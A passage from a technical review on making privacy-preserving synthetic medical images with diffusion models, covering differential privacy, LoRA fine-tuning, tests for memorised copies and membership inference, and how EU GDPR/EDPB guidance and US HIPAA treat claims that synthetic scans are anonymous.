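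Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps most at the two ends of the denoising process. Removing a little noise from a nearly clean image, or turning pure noise into a rough image, works much the same way for most kinds of picture. The steps in between determine the content and have to be learned from the private data. They therefore concentrated training on the middle noise levels, which improved the FID on everyday photographs from 11.6 to 9.8.

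The best evidence on which public data to use comes from classifiers. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers from five sets of starting weights. The table gives the average AUC across five collections.

| Starting weights | Without DP | ε of at most 1 |
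|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Trained on labelled everyday pictures | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Trained on unlabelled everyday pictures | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Trained on X-rays | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Trained on X-rays with DP | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Pretraining on X-rays made a large difference when the later training used DP, but little difference otherwise. The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, so they were also patient data. Pretraining with DP protects those patients too. It lowers AUC by about 0.05 under strict privacy, but still works better than pretraining on everyday pictures.

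Generators may not follow the same pattern. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, including a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to medical images. That version made the best retinal images of the four before fine-tuning but had the worst FID afterwards at $\varepsilon=10$. *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark of DP image generators, also found that public pretraining doesn't always improve results.

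### Combining DP with LoRA

LoRA suits DP because it trains few weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable weight. Clipping limits the length of each scan's gradient to $C$ regardless of the number of trainable weights, but the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of that number. *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains as few as 0.47 million weights with LoRA. The full model of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues has 80 million weights, so with the same settings its noise vector would be about 13 times as long.

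Gong and colleagues prove that LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same privacy guarantee if the clipping limit, noise, batches and number of steps are the same, so LoRA doesn't lower $\varepsilon$ by itself. Its benefit is that the model learns more at a given level of privacy.

When Gong and colleagues applied DP and LoRA to all the attention layers of Stable Diffusion, training collapsed, and on the retinal scans the classifier did no better than guessing. Their method, DP-SAPF, computes clipped and noised gradients for every attention matrix on the private images, then applies LoRA only to the matrices with the largest gradients. Smaller gradients would be lost in the noise, so training the other matrices would mostly damage them. Choosing the matrices used only 0.17% of the privacy budget in a test at $\varepsilon=10$.

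The collapse may be specific to large public models or to the settings in that study. Tsai and colleagues also applied LoRA to the attention layers, but of a latent diffusion model they had pretrained themselves, and got good results. A hospital that tries DP with LoRA should therefore check early whether the images are usable.

### High resolution and loose guarantees

*DPImageBench* concludes that current methods still struggle with high-resolution images. Larger images usually need larger networks and more training, both of which make the added noise more harmful, although image size does not directly enter the privacy calculation.

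Public pretraining data can account for much of the success of differentially private image generators. Tsai and colleagues generated faces of 256 by 256 pixels with an FID of 17.2 at $\varepsilon=10$ and 20.0 at $\varepsilon=1$. In Gong and colleagues' tests at the same size, a classifier trained on synthetic faces from a privately fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model recognised gender with 90.2% accuracy. Images from the same model without fine-tuning gave 89.6%, so almost all of that accuracy came from the public data. No such public model exists for most kinds of scan.

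Having only 3,000 X-rays may be a bigger obstacle for the hospital. Ghalebikesabi, Gong, Daum and their colleagues trained their medical generators on about 42,000 to 302,000 images or exams. With a batch size of 256, a given scan has a 0.6% chance of being used in each training step if the dataset has 42,000 scans, and an 8.5% chance if it has 3,000. The hospital would therefore have to add more noise, train for fewer steps or accept a larger $\varepsilon$. No study discussed here has produced text-conditioned X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels under DP from a few thousand patients.

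Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, argue for using DP anyway, with a very large $\varepsilon$ if necessary. They trained networks to classify skin photographs and to outline liver tumours on CT scans. They calculated how many images an all-powerful attacker could reconstruct. They also ran a real attack, in which a malicious server coordinates training across hospitals, chooses the network and processes one image at a time so that it can calculate each image from its gradient.

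| Task | ε | Performance | Reconstructed, worst case | Reconstructed by the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 51.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver tumours | 1 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | 5.6% | 74.2% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

(Performance is a correlation between prediction and truth for the skin photographs, and the overlap with the true outline for the tumours.)

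Even a tiny amount of noise stopped the attack without measurably reducing performance. But at an $\varepsilon$ of a billion, the mathematical guarantee is meaningless, and the only evidence of protection is that this one attack failed. Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could do better. For more moderate values, Kulynych's team says in SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* that an $\varepsilon$ as high as 100 often limits practical attacks well.

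The result for an $\varepsilon$ of a billion does not carry over easily to generators. The attack had to reconstruct an image from a noisy gradient, whereas someone who downloads a generator can produce images without the gradients. Noise that obscures a scan in one gradient might also average out over thousands of training steps and leave enough of the scan in the weights for the generator to copy it. Neither Ghalebikesabi and colleagues nor Daum and colleagues counted copies, so their results don't show how loose the privacy guarantee can be before copying returns.

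The case is stronger for an $\varepsilon$ of around 10 because it also has some support from theory. In the worked example above, an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a record could raise that chance to at most 0.3%, and a whole X-ray is harder to guess than such a record. But this bound holds only if the $\varepsilon$ applies to the patient. If it applies to single images and the patient has five, $\mu$ rises from 2 to 10 and the bound on reconstruction is practically 100%. Even with one image per patient, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 offers little guaranteed protection against membership inference, which could matter more than reconstruction if the training set comes from a cancer clinic.

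## Testing a claim that synthetic images are anonymous

A hospital can treat synthetic scans as anonymous only if nobody could realistically use them to identify a patient. In the EU, whether scans are anonymous can depend on who receives them and what other information the recipient has. US law lets a hospital use either a checklist or an expert's assessment to decide. Developers usually support a claim of anonymity with technical evidence, such as a search that found no copies of training scans, but most of this evidence covers only part of what the law requires.

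### When EU law treats an image as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an organisation deciding whether information is anonymous has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used", by itself or another person, to identify someone directly or indirectly. These means include singling someone out, and the factors to weigh include cost, time and technology. A copied scan can therefore be personal data even if it has no name on it. It would then also be health data, which organisations may process only under special exceptions.

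The Court of Justice of the EU clarified this test on 4 September 2025 in case C-413/23 P, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of them to the auditing company Deloitte, with a code in place of each author's name. Only the agency could link the codes to names. The judges held that such data can be anonymous for a recipient who can't undo the coding or identify the authors another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. The risk of identification has to be insignificant, for example because identification is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and work.

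The ruling concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the two laws define personal data the same way and courts interpret them together.

For a hospital, the most important part of the ruling is about sharing data. If an organisation gives impersonal data to someone who has reasonable means of identifying the people in it, the data become personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation too. A copied X-ray might be anonymous for a software company that has no other scans and still be personal for a neighbouring clinic with a named archive. By this reasoning, a hospital that posts synthetic images on a public website has to consider the best-equipped recipient who could plausibly download them. Sharing the same images with a few research groups that have no patient archives would be easier to defend.

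The Court of Justice also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them. A hospital that plans to send coded scans to a company to train a generator is therefore not exempt from telling patients just because the company couldn't identify them.

### When a model is anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied the test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about individuals may remain in its weights even if nobody designed it to reveal that information. Regulators should accept a claim of anonymity only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately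 or by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough if the model reproduces the scans of a few patients with rare diseases.

Some models fail any test of anonymity because they are designed to reproduce a particular person. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on one individual's voice recordings to mimic that voice. Regulators would probably take the same view of a DreamBooth model trained to reproduce one patient's anatomy.

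Regulators may expect less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. But the EDPB also wants developers to consider unintended disclosure, so a hospital that offers only a query interface should consider what would happen if someone stole the weights. The EDPB also notes that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

The hospital has to prove that its synthetic images are anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the anonymization measures were effective, it can find that the hospital has breached its duty of accountability. Training on patient scans also counts as processing personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it even if the resulting images are anonymous.

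### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and took comments until 30 October. The final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion, under which data may be anonymous if nobody can use them to single out a person, link records about a person or infer information about a person. The draft follows the Court's approach. This means the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

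Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an individual or if the individual isn't identifiable, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). A hospital would have a good case that a synthetic scan with entirely new anatomy meets the first condition. A copy of a real scan relates to a patient, so the hospital would have to argue that nobody could identify that patient.

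EU lawmakers are also negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They announced this position in October for talks with the European Parliament, so the wording could still change.

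Deciding how small the risk must be takes judgment. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone* (2026), Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall of the assurance company DNV argue that synthetic data need only be "anonymous enough", and propose considering an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort. A neighbouring clinic has the opportunity to match a copied X-ray with little effort, but it has little reason to try, while an insurer may have more. This approach works reasonably well for a known group of recipients. For a public release, a hospital can't know the motives of everyone who will download the files, so it would be unwise to rely on a lack of motivation.

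### The two routes under HIPAA

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It offers two ways to show that information is de-identified. Under Safe Harbor, which Tonekaboni and colleagues describe as the more common method, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifiers and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes and documents that the risk of identification is very small.

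Safe Harbor suits a table of patient records better than a scan. Names and record numbers are simple to remove from an image file, but Safe Harbor's list of identifiers also includes biometric identifiers and full-face photographs or comparable images. A head MRI may well count as a comparable image if software can reconstruct a face from it. It is less clear whether a ribcage or the folds of a brain count as biometric identifiers, although researchers have matched patients by both.

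If the training scans already met the Safe Harbor standard, a copy of one contains only what the hospital could have published anyway. But the standard also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the information could identify a patient. Evidence that a model reproduces patients' scans, or that someone can link them to individuals, could undermine the hospital's position, although Tonekaboni and colleagues consider the law on this point uncertain. The rule may also discourage testing, since a hospital that never looks for copies can more easily say it knew of none.

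Expert Determination is a better fit for generators because the expert can consider who will receive the images, what other scans those recipients may have, and how the model performed in tests for copying. But HIPAA does not set a number for the "very small" risk it allows, so two experts could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A hospital that uses this method should publish the expert's reasoning as well as the conclusion.

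### Predicate singling out

The GDPR mentions singling out without defining it mathematically. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim proposed a definition, predicate singling out, that auditors can apply to synthetic data. A predicate is a description that each record either fits or doesn't, such as "an X-ray of a woman with a pacemaker and a healed fracture of the third left rib". The attacker studies the release, writes a predicate, and succeeds if exactly one record in the training set fits it.

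An attacker can also succeed by luck. If a predicate fits a share $w$ of the population and the training set contains $n$ randomly chosen patients, the chance that it fits exactly one of them is

$$n\,w\,(1-w)^{n-1}$$

For the hospital with 3,000 patients, a description that fits one person in 3,000 succeeds 37% of the time, even if the attacker has never seen the release. A description that fits one person in a billion succeeds about three times in a million. The definition therefore counts only very rare predicates, which almost never succeed by luck. A release is secure if it doesn't help anyone write such a predicate with a noticeably better chance of success.

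Copies of training images make this attack easy. The attacker picks a synthetic image and uses the predicate "nearly identical to this image". If the image is a copy, the predicate fits one patient and practically nobody else. The attacker doesn't have to know which images are copies. If 0.15% of the synthetic images are copies, picking one at random succeeds 0.15% of the time, about 500 times as often as a one-in-a-billion description would by chance.

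The definition is stricter than the law in one respect, because a release fails if an attacker can single out a record, even if the attacker cannot find out whose it is. After the Court's ruling, a regulator might still accept that the remaining risk is insignificant for a particular recipient. But the definition does not test whether someone can link records or infer a patient's diagnosis, which the law also covers, so a release that passes is not necessarily anonymous. A failure is best treated as a warning that the hospital needs a convincing explanation of why nobody could go on to identify the patient.

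### "The images are synthetic"

The simplest claim is that synthetic images can't contain patient data because no patient was scanned to make them. In *Pioneering new paths*, a review of generative models for neurological research, Seiler and Ritter (2024) write that synthetic data do not correspond to a real patient and that their potential "allows bypassing these legal frameworks", meaning laws such as the GDPR and HIPAA. They also cite evidence that diffusion models need large datasets to do more than memorize their training images, and they list privacy risks among the open challenges.

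An image is called synthetic because a model generated it, but it can still be a copy of a patient's scan. Small errors in the copy do not prove that it is anonymous, since the EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model can be inaccurate.

### "The nearest neighbours look different"

Many papers print a few synthetic images next to the most similar training scans to show that they differ. If eight randomly chosen images include no copies, up to 31% of the generator's output could still be copies, at 95% confidence. If the images were chosen for their appearance, the comparison proves nothing about the rest of the output. Which scan counts as most similar also depends on the similarity measure, as it did for Aydin and colleagues' angiograms, so the printed scan may not be the true original.

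A more systematic version measures how often a synthetic image's closest real image comes from the training set rather than from an equally large held-out set. A generator that copies nothing should score about 50%, but if 1% of its images are copies, the expected score is only 50.5%. With 2,000 synthetic images, chance typically shifts the score by about one percentage point up or down, so 20 copies would go unnoticed. This test can reveal widespread copying, but a hospital also needs to inspect the closest pairs of synthetic and real images.

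### "The quality scores are good"

A good quality score is not evidence of privacy, because copies of the training scans would also score well. Many developers nevertheless measure quality. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images, of which 101 reported an automated quality assessment and 50 included judgments by human readers. Human readers who see only the synthetic image are no better than automated scores at detecting copies, since a radiologist should find a copy of a real scan realistic. Their judgments can support a privacy claim only if they compare the image with its closest training scans.

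### "We found no copies"

Suppose the hospital generates 2,000 images, compares them with all its training scans and finds no copies. If the true share of copies is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{2000}$. The highest value of $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For $n=2{,}000$, this gives an upper limit of about 0.15%. A release of 100,000 images from the same generator could then contain up to 150 copies, even if the detector never misses one. The true number may well be zero. The table shows how the limit depends on sample size.

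| Images checked, no copies found | Highest plausible share of copies | Copies in a release of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Real detectors miss some copies, which raises the limit. If the detector finds a share $r$ of copies, the limit becomes roughly $3/(nr)$. The best detector in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues found about 70% of altered copies. At that rate, the limit of 150 copies rises to about 210.

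A hospital that releases a fixed set of images can avoid most of this uncertainty by checking all of them. Suppose it checks all 100,000 with a detector that finds 70% of copies and gets no hits. It can then rule out three or more copies at 95% confidence, because the chance of missing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. This assumes that the detector's misses are independent, which they may not be if several copies are of the same scan.

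A hospital cannot check every image if others can use the model to make new ones. The sample it checks also has to reflect how people will use the model. Suppose one of the hospital's 3,000 captions always returns a copy of a patient's scan and the other 2,999 never return a copy. If the hospital generates 2,000 images, choosing a caption at random for each, it has a 51% chance of never using that caption. An outsider who guesses the caption gets the scan on the first attempt. Only 0.03% of images generated from random captions would be copies on average, but the likelihood of someone extracting this patient's scan is far from insignificant.

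The hospital should therefore report results for each caption. If ten images generated from a caption include no copies, the true rate of copying for that caption could still be as high as 26%. With 500 images and no copies, the limit falls to 0.6%. To save computation, the hospital can first screen captions by how much they change the model's noise prediction, then generate the larger samples only for those that look risky.

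Even a low copy rate can put many copies in a large release. If 0.15% of RoentGen-v2's 565,154 synthetic X-rays were copies, there would be about 850 of them. The true rate could be far lower, but the developers' filter did not look for copies, so its results can't be used to estimate the rate.

### "Membership inference failed"

Patients would have little to fear from the release if no attacker could ever tell whether they were in the training set. But a failed test shows only that one attack did not work, perhaps because the tester chose its settings badly. Testers can guard against this by running the same attack on a model they have deliberately trained for too long. If the attack fails there too, it is too weak for its earlier failure to count as evidence that the images are anonymous.

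An average score can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 30 of the hospital's 3,000 patients with certainty and does no better than guessing for the rest. Its AUC would be

$$0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.5=0.505$$

which most readers would take as a sign of near-perfect privacy. Even the heart MRI generators that Edirisooriya and colleagues called robust had higher AUCs than this.

A better report gives the share of training patients that the attack identifies at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. Small hospitals may struggle to measure this, because with 1,000 held-out patients a 0.1% rate is a single false alarm, and the estimate is mostly chance. The hospital can instead list the training scans with the strongest attack scores and check whether the patients' captions or anatomy explain those scores.

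### "We trained with differential privacy"

DP is the only one of these grounds that provides a guarantee, and that guarantee extends to released weights. The EDPB names DP as an example of privacy-preserving techniques regulators should look for, but does not say what epsilon would be low enough.

DP also limits predicate singling out. If the guarantee covers the replacement of one patient's record, the chance of success with a predicate that fits a share $w$ of the population is at most

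$$n\,(e^{\varepsilon}w+\delta)$$

With 3,000 patients, an epsilon of 1, and a description that fits one person in a billion, the limit on the chance of singling out a patient is about 3% when $\delta=10^{-5}$. Nearly all of that comes from $\delta$. With $\delta=10^{-9}$, the limit falls to about 0.001%. If the hospital followed only the loose rule that $\delta$ should be below one divided by the number of records, the limit could be close to 100%, which would guarantee essentially nothing. A claim that gives epsilon must therefore also give $\delta$. It must also state whether the guarantee protects each image or each patient, and whether it covers trial runs and any patient scans used to train the base model.

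### The eye photographs as a test case

In the Jena study of eye photographs, Uschmann and colleagues claim that their system gives researchers and teachers access to useful images "without revealing personal identities", and they cite the 2025 ruling of the Court of Justice. Their plan to keep the model inside the hospital supports this claim, because outsiders can't search for a better prompt or examine the weights.

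Their other evidence is the filter's detection rate of over 97%, but the number of copies in the released images also depends on how many were generated, which the study does not measure. If 100 of the 2,000 generated images had been copies, about three would have passed the filter, or roughly 0.5% of the 652 images that remained.

To identify a student from such a copy, someone would need another picture of the same iris. A class of optometry students probably doesn't have one, so the claim may well hold for them. An organisation with an iris-recognition database might, and it could see the images if they were posted on a public website. The training photographs in this study came from a public collection, so a copy would have revealed little new, but that would not be true of photographs of the hospital's own patients.

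### What a release should publish

The right evidence depends on what outsiders can do with the release. The table lists the main tests for each form.

| | Fixed set of images | Query interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for copies | Compare every released image with every training scan | Generate many images from each training caption, with the interface's filters on | Do the same without filters, and try to restore training scans from noisy versions |
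| Extraction attack | Look for groups of near-identical images | Repeat prompts up to the limit on requests, and guess captions of rare cases | Add attacks that use the noise predictions and the public base model |
| Membership inference | Use only the released images | Use only what the interface returns | Use the denoising error at several noise levels |
| Protection after release | Terms of use and restrictions on who can download | Logs, limits on requests and a way to shut the service down | Hardly any, so the protection has to come from training |

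For every search, the hospital should report how many altered training scans the detector found and how often it flagged scans of held-out patients. It should give an upper limit with any count of zero. It should also report the number of patients affected, since 150 copies could show 150 people or the same person 150 times, and list results for rare diseases separately.

The training record should also state the number of patients and scans, the number of passes through the data, the base model, the fine-tuning method, and whether the developers removed duplicates and faces. If the captions came from real reports, it should state whether the hospital is publishing them. The EDPB also asks for the ratio of training data to model parameters. The U-Net in the first version of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights, so full fine-tuning on 3,000 X-rays adjusts nearly 290,000 weights per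 X-ray. A ratio like this rules out the argument that the model has no room to store the scans, though it does not prove that the model copies them.

Publishing all of this increases the privacy risk, because someone who knows that the scans came from a certain tumour clinic learns more from a match. The hospital can publish the test results and a general description of the patients, and give the name of the clinic and the list of risky captions only to regulators and independent auditors. The documents on the EDPB's list are already meant for regulators. They include the threat model, the advice of the hospital's data protection officer, and a record of who tested the model, when and how.

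If the hospital offers the model through an interface, it needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its filters, and when researchers publish a stronger attack. It can respond to a bad result by blocking prompts or closing the service. It can't do this after releasing the weights, yet recital 26 requires it to consider future as well as present technology. Before releasing weights trained on private scans, a hospital should therefore ask for more than a list of failed attacks. The strongest support would be a DP guarantee for each patient with a small epsilon and a very small $\delta$. Without one, the hospital would have to argue from tests alone that extraction is unlikely for every patient, including those with rare captions, and will stay unlikely after the release.
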